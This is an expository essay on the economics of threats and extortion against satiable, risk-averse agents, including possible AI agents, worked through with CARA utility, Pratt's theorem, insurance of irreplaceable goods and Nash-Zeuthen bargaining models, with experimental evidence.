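A guarantor that pays in money can only make up for losses that money can offset. *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* (Cook and Graham, 1977) analyses goods with no market equivalent, such as good health, a family pet or the life of a spouse, and defines two money values for such a good. The ransom is the most its owner would pay to keep it. The compensation is the smallest payment that would make the owner as well off without it as with it, and it is infinite if no payment would be enough.

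For a satiated agent, these two values can differ greatly. Suppose the CARA agent with $800 also has a dog, which adds 0.01 to its utility however much money it has. Losing the dog would be about 1% as bad as losing all its money. By Cook and Graham's definition, the ransom is about $343, because paying that much would also lower the agent's utility by 0.01. The compensation is infinite, because no amount of extra money could add more than about 0.0003 to its utility. For a linear agent that values its dog at 1% of its $800, both values are $8.

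Money does less to console a more satiated agent. The agent's indifference to more money makes it willing to give up $343 for something of fairly small importance, but also leaves a guarantor unable to help it.

The agent also wouldn't want to insure the dog. Cook and Graham show that a risk-averse owner who can buy insurance at a fair price will fully insure a replaceable good, but will buy less than full cover for an irreplaceable one whose ransom rises with wealth. Such an owner insures until an extra dollar is worth as much after the loss as without it. In the example, an extra dollar is worth the same whether or not the agent has its dog, so the agent would buy no cover. Cook and Graham similarly expect a household to insure its members only for their net financial contribution plus funeral expenses.

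Guards still work for irreplaceable goods, but duplicates and insurance don't. A fence can protect a dog as well as a safe, while a large bank balance is no protection against a threat to the dog. Similarly, insurers may provide legal help and credit monitoring after a data leak, which limits the damage, but nobody can make the data secret again.

### How much a satiable agent is likely to own

A threatener can extract little from a satiable agent that owns little, whatever the agent's critical risk. The CARA agent that would pay up to $9,540 out of $10,000 to avoid a 1% chance of total loss would pay at most $91 if it had only $500. A threatener who had to spend $100 preparing the threat would then lose money.

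There is some reason to expect satiable agents to own little. Someone who wants only a boat can stop earning once they have it. A CARA agent always wants more but is very reluctant to take risks to get it. With α = 0.01, it would turn down any bet with an even chance of losing $70, no matter how large the prize or how rich it already was. If a share fund returned on average 5% a year more than a savings account, with normally distributed returns and a standard deviation of 20%, the agent would keep about $125 in the fund whether it had $1,000 or $1 million, and would earn roughly an extra $6 a year. *Risk-Averse AIs* therefore argues that AIs like this could hardly grow their wealth by investing.

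Satiable agents could still become rich safely. A CARA agent would accept a gift of $1 million and let it earn interest. It may also need a lot to be satisfied. With α = 0.000001, another value considered in *Risk-Averse AIs*, an agent needs $5 million to reach the 99.3% satisfaction that an agent with α = 0.01 gets from $500. *Can the AI be satisfied* points out that an AI might be satisfied only by a whole solar system or galaxy.

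The prospect of threats gives an agent a reason to save. To be sure of having $500 left after somebody destroys $10,000, it must own $10,500. But the larger its reserve, the more a threatener can take. It could partly avoid this problem by turning its surplus into things a threatener can't use, such as knowledge, as Baumann recommends to potential targets in general. This should be easier for a satiable agent, because it needs the money less.

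More basically, an agent may control far more than it owns. *Risk-Averse AIs* expects AIs to run companies and advise world leaders regardless of what they are paid, and compares paying them to a dictator giving expensive wine to his generals. A general who wants only wine still commands an army, which a threatener would want. The argument that there is little to extract therefore fails for any agent in this position. If the agent also cares how its clients fare, a threatener can threaten them, however modest the agent's own needs are.

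The guarantee is still useful when the threat is only to the agent's own wealth. Suppose the agent with $800 manages $1 million for a client, and betraying the client would lower its utility by 0.01. Without the guarantee, a threat to take everything it owns would make it hand over the million if it thought the chance of punishment was above about 1%. If a guarantor will restore it to $500, punishment lowers its utility by only 0.0064, so it will refuse even if it is certain that the threatener will take everything.

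## Whether the cost of paying falls faster than the harm

Both arguments start from the fact that an agent with nearly as much as it wants puts little value on a few hundred dollars more or less. People who expect such an agent to give in apply this to the money it would hand over, while people who expect it to stand firm apply it to the money the threatener would destroy. Both groups are right about the loss they consider, but the critical risk depends on how the two losses compare.

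Suppose a threatener demands $100 and says it will destroy $300 of the target's money if the target refuses. As a CARA agent with α = 0.01 gets richer, the utility it would lose by paying and the utility it would lose if the threat were carried out shrink by the same factor.

| Wealth | Utility lost by paying $100 | Utility lost if $300 is destroyed | Critical risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $400 | 0.031 | 0.35 | 9% |
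| $800 | 0.00058 | 0.0064 | 9% |
| $1,200 | 0.000011 | 0.00012 | 9% |

The cost of paying and the harm both fall by a factor of about 3,000 between the first row and the last. With $1,200, the agent would hardly miss either $100 or $300, and it responds to the threat exactly as it did when it had $400.

Low marginal utility alone therefore doesn't determine whether an agent will concede more readily. *Risk-Averse AIs* argues that an AI that gets little utility from its thousandth dollar might still work as hard for it as for its tenth, because differences in utility only describe which gambles an agent prefers. Similarly, an agent that values its dollars very little might still refuse to pay when threatened with losing slightly more than the amount demanded.

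### A fixed loss under CARA

The general formula takes two lines. Let d be the demand and L the number of dollars the threatener would destroy. For a CARA agent with wealth w,

cost of paying = e^(−α(w−d)) − e^(−αw) = e^(−αw) × (e^(αd) − 1)

harm = e^(−α(w−L)) − e^(−αw) = e^(−αw) × (e^(αL) − 1)

Wealth appears only in the factor e^(−αw), which cancels when one is divided by the other:

critical risk = (e^(αd) − 1) / (e^(αL) − 1)

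With d = $100 and L = $300, the CARA agent's critical risk is 1.72 / 19.1, or 9%, and a linear agent's is d / L, or 33%, both at every level of wealth. So the CARA agent concedes more readily than the linear agent, but its readiness to concede doesn't depend on its wealth. The earlier guarantor example also gave 9% because a guarantor who would restore an agent with $800 to $500 reduces a threat of total loss to a threat to destroy $300.

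The size of the threat matters much more to the CARA agent. If the threatener could destroy $600 instead of $300, the linear agent's critical risk would halve to 17%, while the CARA agent's would fall to 0.4%, about one twenty-first of what it was. In *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Baumann left open how a threatener would choose the size of a threat when bigger ones cost more to carry out. In his example, Alice spends $500 to destroy $10,000. At that rate, going from $300 to $600 would raise her cost from $15 to $30. For the extra $15, she would get a much larger proportional drop in critical risk against a CARA agent than against a linear one.

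### Pratt's comparison of risk aversion

The gap between 9% and 33% is an instance of a general theorem from John Pratt's *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large*, first published in 1964. Pratt measured an agent's absolute risk aversion at wealth w by

r(w) = −u″(w) / u′(w)

Here u′ is the slope of the utility curve, meaning the value of one more dollar, and u″ is the rate at which that slope changes. The ratio −u″/u′ doesn't depend on the arbitrary unit of utility. It is the proportional rate at which the value of one more dollar falls as wealth rises, which is zero for a linear agent and α for a CARA agent.

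Suppose one agent has a higher r than another at every level of wealth. Pratt proved that this is equivalent to several other ways of being more risk-averse, which *[Paper Note] Risk aversion in the small and in the large* (2024) lists. One is that, for any levels of wealth v < w ≤ x < y, the utility gained by going from x to y, divided by the utility gained by going from v to w, is never larger for the more risk-averse agent.

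To apply this to threats, let y be the target's wealth if the threatener leaves it alone, x and w both its wealth after paying, and v its wealth after punishment. The fraction is then Baumann's r₂, and a lower r₂ means a lower critical risk. So if two agents face the same three outcomes, the more risk-averse one concedes at least as readily.

A short proof starts by rescaling both agents' utilities so that being left alone is worth 1 and being punished is worth 0. An agent's critical risk is then 1 minus its utility of having paid. *Arrow-Pratt Characterization of Comparative Risk Aversion* (Crawford, 1991) shows that the more risk-averse agent's utility is a concave function of the other agent's, so its graph is straight or bends downwards. The graph runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so it never falls below the straight line between those points. The more risk-averse agent therefore gives having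 paid at least as high a utility as the other agent does. For example, if the outcomes are $800 when left alone, $700 after paying and $500 when punished, the utility of having paid is 0.67 for the linear agent and 0.91 for the CARA agent.

Every risk-averse agent, with or without a ceiling on its utility, therefore concedes to a demand for money at least as readily as a linear agent does, whether the threat is to part or all of its wealth. For example, with $800, the insatiable agent that gains the same utility from every doubling of its wealth would pay $100 to avoid losing $300 if the risk of that loss were above 28%. The linear agent would pay only if the risk were above 33%.

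Crawford points out that Pratt's condition doesn't rank every pair of agents. An agent with utility u(w) = −1/w, which rises towards a ceiling of zero, has absolute risk aversion of 2/w. This is lower than the CARA agent's 0.01 when the −1/w agent has more than $200 and higher when it has less. If both agents have $800 and a threatener demands $100 and could destroy $300, the critical risk is 24% for the −1/w agent and 9% for the CARA agent. If the threatener could instead leave them with just $1, the order reverses, with critical risks of about 0.018% for the −1/w agent and 0.058% for the CARA agent.

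Some satiable agents aren't risk-averse over the relevant range. Suppose somebody has $5,050, wants only a $5,000 boat, and has no use for part of a boat. They couldn't buy the boat after paying $100 or after losing $300. Their critical risk is therefore 100%, and they are much less willing to concede than a linear agent. With $5,200 they could pay and still buy the boat, so their critical risk would be zero. Most discussions of satiability assume smoothly diminishing returns, and the results here depend on that assumption.

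### If paying doesn't end the danger

The theorem compares a gamble with a certainty, so it applies only if paying ends the danger. If the threatener might punish the target even after being paid, the target is choosing between two gambles. Ross (1981) argues in *Some Stronger Measures of Risk Aversion in the Small and the Large* that Pratt's measure is generally too weak for such comparisons.

A more cautious agent can then be the one that refuses. Suppose a CARA agent and a linear agent each have $800, and a threatener demands $100 from each. The threatener will certainly destroy $300 of an agent's money if it refuses, and has a 50% chance of doing so even if it pays. Refusing leaves an agent with $500, while paying leaves it with either $700 or $400, which is $550 on average, so the linear agent pays. The CARA agent refuses because a certain $500 gives it a utility of 0.9933, while the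 gamble gives it an expected utility of only 0.9904. Ending up with $400 instead of $500 would lower its utility more than ending up with $700 would raise it.

Economists know this problem from the study of prevention, which means spending money to make an accident less likely. According to R. Peter, Dionne and Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that greater risk aversion in Pratt's sense can lead to less prevention, which puzzled economists for decades. *Should More Risk-Averse Agents Exert More Effort?* (Jullien, Salanié and Salanié, 1999) gives conditions under which it leads to more. With threats, greater risk aversion can make a target less willing to pay only if paying makes the worst outcome worse. This doesn't happen under a total-loss threat, where the worst outcome is the same whether or not the target has paid.

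### What happens as one agent gets richer

Pratt's theorem also covers a single agent at two levels of wealth. Crawford treats the poorer and richer versions of the agent as two people facing the same gains and losses. If the agent's absolute risk aversion falls as it gets richer, the richer version has the higher critical risk and so concedes less readily. The reverse holds if its absolute risk aversion rises.

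The agent with utility −1/w shows the first pattern. Its critical risk works out as

critical risk = (d / L) × (w − L) / (w − d)

For d = $100 and L = $300, this is 11% when the agent has $400 and 24% when it has $800. At $10,000 it is almost 33%, the same as the linear agent's. The agent becomes harder to threaten as it approaches its ceiling. Between $400 and $800, the cost of paying falls by a factor of nearly five, but the harm falls by a factor of ten. The harm falls faster because losing $300 would leave an agent that has $400 with only $100, where each dollar is worth a great deal, while an agent that has $800 would still have $500.

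Quadratic utility gives the opposite pattern. Take an agent whose utility is −(1,000 − w)², which peaks at $1,000. If it is s dollars short of the peak, its critical risk is

critical risk = (d / L) × (2s + d) / (2s + L)

For the same demand and loss, this is 24% at $800 and 11% at the $1,000 peak, where the formula reduces to (d / L)², or one ninth. The slope of the curve is zero at the peak, so the first dollar lost lowers utility very little, and each further dollar lowers it more than the one before. Losing three times as much is therefore nine times as bad. This agent becomes easier to threaten as it becomes satiated, which is what the first argument predicts.

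Both agents' utility approaches a ceiling as wealth grows, but their absolute risk aversion changes in opposite directions. The first agent's is 2/w, which falls towards zero, while the second's is 1/(1,000 − w), which grows without limit as wealth nears 1,000. Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) lies between the two. According to *Risk-Averse AIs*, it is the only kind of risk aversion under which an agent accepts the same bets at every level of wealth.

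Absolute risk aversion that falls with wealth seems much more realistic for people. Quadratic utility implies that people take less risk as they get richer, which Sarnat (1974), in *A Note on the Implications of Quadratic Utility for Portfolio Theory*, says "contradicts everyday experience". If that is right, a threat to destroy a fixed sum probably sways people less as they get richer, even if they also become satiated. This doesn't show that the same is true of artificial agents, whose designers might aim for a utility function with a different shape.

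### Small remainders

*Risk-Averse AIs* predicts that real AIs will only approximate CARA preferences. When an agent is near satiation, even a tiny departure from exact CARA can determine how it responds to a threat.

The agent with mixed preferences from earlier is a CARA agent with another use for money, worth a millionth of a unit of utility per dollar. That use hardly affected its response to a total-loss threat, but it matters much more against a threat to destroy $300. The agent's critical risk for a $100 demand is 10% when it has $800, 26% when it has $1,200 and 33% when it has $10,000. At $10,000, the CARA part of its utility is so flat that only the other use affects its choice, so it weighs the $100 against the $300 as a linear agent would.

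Things other than money can matter even more. Suppose a pure CARA agent slightly dislikes giving in to threats, by 0.0001 units of utility. At $400 the dislike has no visible effect, and the agent's critical risk is still 9%. At $1,200 its critical risk is 94%, and with a little more money it would refuse even if punishment were certain. This happens because the dislike stays the same size while the utility of the $300 shrinks as the agent gets richer.

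The same effect can also help the threatener. Suppose the agent doesn't mind giving in, but having $300 destroyed would also disrupt its work, a further loss of 0.001 units. Its critical risk is then 8% at $800 and 0.9% at $1,200, because the harm from the disruption stays the same while the loss of $100 comes to matter very little to the agent. If the agent also dislikes giving in, its critical risk settles at about 10%, the ratio of the dislike (0.0001 units) to the disruption (0.001 units).

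So a highly satiated agent's response to a modest threat may have little to do with money. This supports the second argument when the threatener demands something the agent minds doing, and the first when the punishment would hurt the agent in a way money doesn't measure. A threatener who knows only that the agent is satiated can't tell which case applies.

### Total losses, shares of wealth and hard caps

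If the threat is to take everything, the critical risk falls as any risk-averse agent gets richer, whether its absolute risk aversion rises or falls. This is because paying reduces a richer agent's utility by less, and losing everything reduces it by more.

The utility function −1/w has to be modified slightly to show this, because it has no lower limit as wealth approaches zero. Suppose the agent has a further $100 that nobody can take, so that its utility is −1/(w + 100), where w is its other wealth. When w rises from $400 to $800, the agent becomes less ready to concede $100 to a threatener who can destroy $300 (its critical risk rises from 17% to 25%), but more ready to concede $100 to one who can take everything except the protected $100 (its critical risk falls from 6.3% to 1.6%).

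A threatener might also set both the demand and the loss as shares of the target's wealth. The result then depends on relative risk aversion, which is absolute risk aversion multiplied by wealth. Crawford gives a version of the theorem for this case. Suppose the threatener demands one eighth of the target's wealth and threatens three eighths. The −1/w agent's relative risk aversion is 2 at every level of wealth, so its critical risk stays at 24%. The CARA agent's relative risk aversion rises with wealth, and its critical risk falls from 19% at $400 to 9% at $800 and 1.6% at $1,600. A CARA agent therefore avoids becoming easier to threaten as it gets richer only if the threats don't grow with its wealth.

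A hard cap produces several of these results at different levels of wealth. Suppose an agent's utility rises linearly up to $5,000 and then stops. With $5,000 or less, it behaves like a linear agent, with a critical risk of 33% for our $100 demand and $300 loss. With $5,050, paying would leave it $50 below the cap and punishment would leave it $250 below, so its critical risk is 20%. From $5,100 up to just under $5,300, it can pay entirely with money above the cap but would still be hurt by the loss, so its critical risk is zero. At $5,300 and above, losing $300 wouldn't hurt it either, so the threat gives it no reason to pay.

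A threatener could easily misjudge this. A $300 threat might get $100 out of somebody with $5,250 even if they thought it very unlikely to be carried out, but it would give somebody with $5,300 no reason to pay. Ellsberg called successful blackmail an art because estimates of payoffs and risks are subjective. With a hard cap, a small error about the target's payoffs can determine whether the threat works.

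The table collects the cases. The demand is $100 except in the rows on shares of wealth, and a partial loss is $300.

| Shape of utility | Type of threat | Critical risk as the agent nears satiation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falling absolute risk aversion, such as −1/w | Partial loss | Rises, from 11% at $400 to 24% at $800 |
| Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) | Partial loss | Stays at 9% |
| Rising absolute risk aversion, such as quadratic | Partial loss | Falls, from 24% at $800 to 11% at $1,000 |
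| Hard cap at $5,000 | Partial loss | 33% up to the cap, then falls to zero, then the threat loses all force |
| −1/w | Demand and loss are fixed shares of wealth | Stays at 24% |
| CARA | Demand and loss are fixed shares of wealth | Falls, from 19% at $400 to 1.6% at $1,600 |
| Any of these shapes, with a floor on utility | Total loss | Falls, to zero under a hard cap once slack covers the demand |

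For comparison, a linear agent, which never nears satiation, has a critical risk of 33% in every row except the last, where it is d / w.

### Small threats

The shape of the curve matters much less when little money is at stake. The next table gives the most that the CARA agent and the linear agent would pay to avoid losing various sums.

| Threatened loss | CARA, 50% chance | Linear, 50% chance | CARA, 1% chance | Linear, 1% chance |
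| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $10 | $5.12 | $5 | $0.11 | $0.10 |
| $100 | $62 | $50 | $1.70 | $1 |
| $300 | $236 | $150 | $17 | $3 |
| $1,000 | $931 | $500 | $540 | $10 |

When the threatened loss is $10, the CARA agent and the linear agent would pay almost the same amount to avoid it. When the loss is $100 and the chance of punishment is even, the CARA agent would pay up to $62 and the linear agent up to $50. The other smooth agents fall in between. If each has $800, the −1/w agent would pay up to $53 and the quadratic agent up to $55.

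The extra $12 that the CARA agent would pay is its risk premium, which HET Website's *The Theory of Risk Aversion* defines as the most an agent would give up on average to be rid of a risk. Pratt showed that for small risks the premium is roughly half the variance of the loss multiplied by r(w). An even chance of losing $100 has a variance of 2,500, so the formula gives ½ × 2,500 × 0.01, or $12.50, close to the exact figure of $12.01. The formula doesn't include the ceiling or the agent's distance from it. The variance grows with the square of the threatened loss, so a loss ten times smaller has a premium about a hundred times smaller.

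The premium grows faster than the loss. The CARA agent would pay 2.5% more than the linear agent to avoid an even chance of losing $10, and 86% more to avoid an even chance of losing $1,000. Zeckhauser and Keeler call this pattern size-of-risk aversion in *Another Type of Risk Aversion* (1970).

The quadratic agent at its peak is an exception, because the slope of its curve is zero there. With a 50% chance of punishment, it would pay up to 71% of the threatened loss, whether that loss were $100 or $1. The hard-cap agent is also an exception near its cap, because its curve has a corner there.

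A satiable agent responds to a small enough threat almost as a linear agent would, but how small depends on α. For a CARA agent with α = 0.01, $100 is enough to make a visible difference. With α = 0.000001, a CARA agent that is nearly satiated at $5 million would have a critical risk of 33.3% for a $100 demand and a $300 loss, virtually the same as a linear agent's. If the threat were to take the whole $5 million and the demand were still $100, the CARA agent's critical risk would be about one in 1.5 million, compared with one in 50,000 for the linear agent.

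Rabin (2000), in *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion*, argues that this holds generally. An agent whose utility curve bends enough to make it cautious about modest sums must be absurdly cautious about large ones. For example, an agent that always turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. So an agent whose attitude to large sums is at all reasonable should respond to modest threats almost exactly as a linear agent would.

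Real people are often cautious about modest sums, which Rabin attributes mainly to loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size. In its simplest form, loss aversion wouldn't make them give in to threats more readily, because paying $100 and having $300 destroyed are both losses. If every lost dollar counts double, the ratio of the payment to the harm stays the same, and the critical risk is still one third.

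### Which parts of each argument survive

The first argument is right that, if paying ends the danger, a risk-averse satiable agent gives in to demands for money at least as readily as a linear agent with the same wealth. It is also right that the difference becomes enormous when the threatener can take nearly everything. But the low cost of paying does not imply that becoming satiated always makes an agent easier to threaten. For a fixed loss, that is true only if the agent's absolute risk aversion rises with wealth, or if the agent has a hard cap and the loss is bigger than its slack.

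The second argument is right that the harm can shrink as fast as the cost of paying, or faster. If absolute risk aversion falls with wealth, which seems the most natural assumption about people, a fixed threat becomes less effective as the agent gets richer. But when the threatener wants money, greater wealth only raises the agent's critical risk towards the linear agent's, never above it. A risk-averse agent can be harder to move than a linear one only if conceding means losing something besides money.

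## Whether cautious parties get worse terms in bargaining

In every example so far, the threatener named a demand and the target could only accept or refuse it. Many threateners would haggle instead, and then the target's caution might affect how much it concedes as well as whether it concedes. Economists have mostly studied the effect of caution in ordinary bargaining, where nobody makes a threat. Their best-known result is that the more cautious party gets worse terms. This result has an exception that matters for extortion, and only modest support from experiments with people.

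### Zeuthen's rule

The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen proposed in 1930 that the next concession in a negotiation comes from the party less willing to risk a breakdown. Dias and Vetschera (2022), in *Two-party Bargaining Processes Based on Subjective Expectations*, set the rule out for a buyer and a seller who have each made an offer. Either party can accept the other's offer or hold out for its own, and holding out is a gamble because the talks might collapse. A party is indifferent between the two when the chance of collapse is

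(utility of its own offer − utility of the other's offer) / (utility of its own offer − utility of breakdown)

This is the same critical risk as for a threat, except that the party's own offer replaces being left alone, the other party's offer replaces paying, and breakdown replaces punishment. The party with the lower critical risk concedes.

Suppose a linear party and a CARA agent with α = 0.01 must agree on how to divide $100 or both get nothing. Each opens by asking for $70 and offering the other $30. The linear party's critical risk is 40/70, or 57%. For the CARA agent, $70 is worth 0.503 and $30 is worth 0.259, so its critical risk is 49%. Because its risk is lower, it has to concede first. Lowering its demand to $59 is enough, because its critical risk is then 41.8% and the linear party's is 41.4%, so the linear party has to concede next.

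### Nash's solution

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash asked what conditions a reasonable agreement should meet. He assumed that both parties are highly rational, equally skilled at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He imposed four conditions: no other possible agreement would be better for both parties, parties in identical positions are treated identically, the units used to measure each party's utility don't affect the outcome, and removing an agreement the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the one they choose. The only rule that meets all four selects the agreement that maximises the product of the two parties' gains in utility over what they would get without an agreement.

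Zeuthen's rule leads to the same place. Call the parties' utility functions u and v, and set both to zero at breakdown. If the first party has offered A and the second has offered B, the first concedes when

(u(A) − u(B)) / u(A) < (v(B) − v(A)) / v(B)

which rearranges to

u(A) × v(A) < u(B) × v(B)

So the party whose offer has the smaller product concedes, and its new offer must have a larger product than the other party's. In the example, the product is 0.503 × 30, or 15.1, for the CARA agent's opening offer and 0.259 × 70, or 18.1, for the linear party's. The concessions raise the product until it reaches its maximum, which is Nash's solution. Dias and Vetschera note that this works if both utility functions are concave, and that otherwise the parties may stop at an agreement that is better only than nearby ones.

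To divide the $100, the parties maximise (1 − e^(−0.01x)) × (100 − x), where x is the CARA agent's share. The CARA agent gets $44.29 and the linear party gets $55.71, whereas two linear parties would get $50 each. The gap is much wider when there is more to divide.

| Sum to divide | CARA agent gets | Linear party gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | $44 | $56 |
| $1,000 | $218 | $782 |
| $10,000 | $457 | $9,543 |

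These figures don't depend on how rich the CARA agent is, because its wealth only rescales its utility gains, and Nash's third condition makes the scale irrelevant. Wealth does affect how much of the $100 the other satiable agents discussed earlier get.

| Utility function | Share with $400 | Share with $800 | Share with $980 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1/w | $47.21 | $48.53 | $48.79 |
| CARA | $44.29 | $44.29 | $44.29 |
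| Quadratic, with its peak at $1,000 | $48.91 | $46.48 | $17.61 |

All three agents get worse terms than a linear agent, but only the quadratic agent's terms get worse as it nears satiation. The same pattern holds for a threat to destroy a fixed sum, and in both cases it depends on how each agent's absolute risk aversion changes with wealth.

### The 1981 theorem and what drives it

Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler (1981) proved in general that if one party becomes more risk-averse in Pratt's sense at every level of wealth, and the possible agreements involve no risk, the other party gets more. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, restate the theorem and give a condition that helps to explain it. At Nash's solution, one more dollar would raise each party's gain in utility by the same proportion. For a risk-averse party, the last dollar is worth less than the average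 dollar, so at an even split one more dollar would raise its gain by a smaller proportion than it would raise a risk-neutral party's. The proportions are equal when the risk-averse party gets a smaller share.

Rausser and Simon's main point is that the theorem depends on a narrow range of risks. Aversion to gambles that might end in breakdown, or in something nearly as bad, weakens a bargainer, but aversion to gambles among good outcomes has no fixed effect. They show that for any bargainer, one can construct a tougher one who is more risk-averse about everything except the very worst outcomes. Their most striking example of a weak bargainer cares enormously about reaching some agreement and hardly at all about which one. Its utility rises steeply over the first sliver of the pie and then slowly in a straight line. It is therefore neutral towards almost every gamble whose outcomes all exceed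 that sliver, yet it ends up with little more than the sliver.

That roughly describes a satiable agent that has nothing yet. If an agent needs $10 and has no use for more, Nash's solution gives it $10 of the $100 and its opponent $90. An agent that needs $70 and has no use for more would get $50, just as a linear agent would, because its cap is above $50. In ordinary trade, an agent that is already satiated keeps what it came with if the talks fail, so a breakdown doesn't put it on the steep part of its utility curve, but a threat of total loss would if carried out.

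The theorem also depends on its assumptions about how people bargain and treat risk. Osborne (1985), in *The Role of Risk Aversion in a Simple Bargaining Model*, studied a contest between parties who are unsure about each other and found that one party's greater risk aversion can hurt the opponent. A party may even want to seem more cautious than it is. *On Risk Aversion in the Rubinstein Bargaining Game* covers bargainers who take turns making offers and prefer to settle early, and finds that risk aversion may also raise a bargainer's payoff in that setting. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, used a theory in which caution comes from how an agent weighs probabilities, while each dollar keeps the same value. Such caution makes no difference to a bargain whose outcome is certain. A satiable agent can't rely on this result to avoid worse terms, because its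 caution comes from how it values dollars.

### When the agreement is itself a gamble

Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, found an exception to the rule that cautious parties get worse terms. When an agreement could leave a party worse off than not signing, as with a joint venture that may fail, a cautious party needs better terms to make signing worth the risk.

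A game with lottery tickets shows how this reverses the result. Two parties divide 100 tickets. Each ticket gives its holder a 1% chance of a $300 prize, and a party that doesn't win gets $100. If they can't agree on a division, each gets a fixed sum for certain. Put each party's utility at 1 for $300 and 0 for $100, and let a and b be the two parties' utilities from the fixed sum. Nash's solution gives the first party a share of

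(1 + a − b) / 2

If the fixed sum is $150, a party that signs and loses the lottery ends up $50 worse off than if it had walked away. The linear party's utility from $150 is 0.25, because $150 is a quarter of the way from $100 to $300. The CARA agent's is 0.46, because the first $50 above $100 matters most to it, so the CARA agent gets 60% of the tickets. If the fixed sum is $50, even losing the lottery is better than walking away. The utility of $50 is −0.25 for the linear party and −0.75 for the CARA agent, so the CARA agent gets only 25% of the tickets.

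The same agent can bargain well in one game and badly in another, because caution steers it away from whichever option could leave it worst off. In most extortion that option is refusal, but it may be payment if the threatener can't be trusted to stop. The threatener described earlier is certain to destroy $300 if refused, and has an even chance of destroying it even if paid. If destroying the money costs her $15, a linear target pays $71 under Nash's solution, while the CARA agent pays only $32. A threatener known for punishing targets who have paid therefore gets less from cautious targets than from bold ones.

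### Choosing the threat

Nash's first model takes the consequences of disagreement as given, but in extortion the threatener chooses them. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extends the theory to cover this case. Each party first chooses what it will threaten to do if they don't agree. The two threats together determine what each would get from disagreement, and the parties bargain from there. Both choose their threats with the later bargain in mind, and since they reach agreement, neither has to carry out its threat.

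Suppose a threatener with linear utility can destroy L dollars of the target's money at a cost to herself of c. The parties settle on the payment that maximises the product of their gains over having the threat carried out, which are the harm the target avoids, net of its payment, and the threatener's payment plus the c she saves. For a linear target the payment is

(L − c) / 2

Alice can press a button that would destroy Bob's $10,000 and cost her $500, so Bob would pay her $4,750 not to press it. A CARA agent with the same $10,000 would pay $9,538. The next table keeps Alice's cost at $1 for every $20 destroyed.

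| Money threatened | Cost to the threatener | Linear target pays | CARA target pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $100 | $5 | $47.50 | $54 |
| $300 | $15 | $142.50 | $189 |
| $1,000 | $50 | $475 | $777 |
| $10,000 | $500 | $4,750 | $9,538 |

A threatener gets 47.5% of the amount she threatens from a target with linear utility, whatever the size of the threat. From a target with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), she gets 54% of a small threat and 95% of a large one, so she has more reason to make the large threat.

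The threatener also has reason to make threats that would hurt her badly if she carried them out. A linear target would pay only if L is greater than c, meaning that the threat would cost the target more than the threatener. Baumann guessed this condition when he proposed that his ratio t must be above 1, and here it follows from a model. It does not hold for a CARA target, which would pay something as long as c is below (e^(αL) − 1) / α, or $1,909 for a threat to destroy $300. If carrying out that threat would also cost the threatener $300, the linear target would pay nothing and the CARA target would pay $133.

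An agent with $5,250 whose utility is capped at $5,000 would pay the entire $250 above the cap to avoid losing $300, while a target with linear utility would pay $142.50.

Targets can make threats too. Suppose the target can respond by spending $50 to destroy $500 of the threatener's money. With $300 at stake, a linear target would pay $142.50 without this counter-threat, but with it, the threatener pays the target $82.50 to call off both threats. The CARA target still pays $147, down from $189. Retaliating would add $50 to its losses at the point where each dollar matters most to it, so the counter-threat helps it less in the bargaining.

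### Experiments with people

These predictions were difficult to test because risk attitudes are hard to observe outside a laboratory. *Risk Aversion in Bargaining* (Murnighan, Roth and Schoumaker 1985, published in a journal in 1988) reported three experiments designed to test them. *Laboratory Experimentation in Economics* (Roth 1986) describes the method. The researchers first measured each participant's caution with a series of choices, typically between $5 for certain and a lottery that paid either $16 or $4. They then paired more cautious participants with less cautious ones to divide lottery tickets, in games like the one with the $300 prize. Each pair played one game in which the payment for failing to agree was larger than the lottery's smaller prize and one in which it was smaller.

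The more cautious player did better in the first game than in the second, as Nash's theory predicts, so the experiments support both the 1981 theorem and the 1982 exception. The confirmation is modest, according to the French abstract of the 1985 version, and the effect of caution was smaller than some effects that the theory rules out.

Those other effects came from earlier experiments in which each player could win only one prize or nothing, so attitudes to risk could not affect the results. In one of them, one player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5. The theory predicts an even split of the tickets whatever the prizes are and whoever knows about them. But when the $5 player knew that the other would win $20, agreements clustered around both the even split and a split that gave the $5 player 80% of the tickets, which made the two players' average winnings equal. A shared idea of what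 was fair or plausible could thus move a settlement by 30 percentage points.

Because the stakes were small, the modest result is less damaging to the theory than it looks. If the three sums in a bargaining game were $16, $4 and $5, a CARA agent with α = 0.01 facing a linear opponent should get 50.2% of the tickets, which is too close to half for anyone to detect the difference. People who are visibly cautious over a few dollars must have more sharply curved utility functions than this, or be cautious for reasons that utility functions don't capture. Neither possibility would help much in predicting how they would bargain over their life savings.

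Dickinson, in *The Effects of Beliefs versus Risk Preferences on Bargaining Outcomes*, later measured bargainers' optimism as well as their risk aversion. Sixty-three pairs bargained for 15 rounds over about $2 a round. If they failed to agree, both players got nothing in some rounds, and a random draw decided the split in others. Sellers settled for about 13 cents less for each one-point rise in measured risk aversion, but buyers' risk aversion had no clear effect. Optimism about the random draw affected how often talks failed, while risk aversion did not, and Dickinson concludes that optimism mattered more overall. In a separate take-it-or-leave-it game over $20, more risk-averse responders were willing to accept less.

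Zeuthen's rule can accommodate this. In Dias and Vetschera's version, a party compares the other's offer with what it expects to get, which may be less than it is asking for. If the opening offers are again $70 and $30, and the linear party expects to settle halfway between them, at $50, its critical risk is 20/50, or 40%. The CARA agent's is still 49% if it expects to get its full $70, so the linear party concedes first even though it is less cautious.

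Some later evidence favors the party that carries the risk. In *Bargaining with a Residual Claimant*, Embrey, Hyndman and Riedl (2014) had one player negotiate a fixed payment while the other took whatever was left of an uncertain sum. The player exposed to the risk was able to gain from it, which fits Roth and Rothblum's reasoning that people want compensation for signing a risky agreement.

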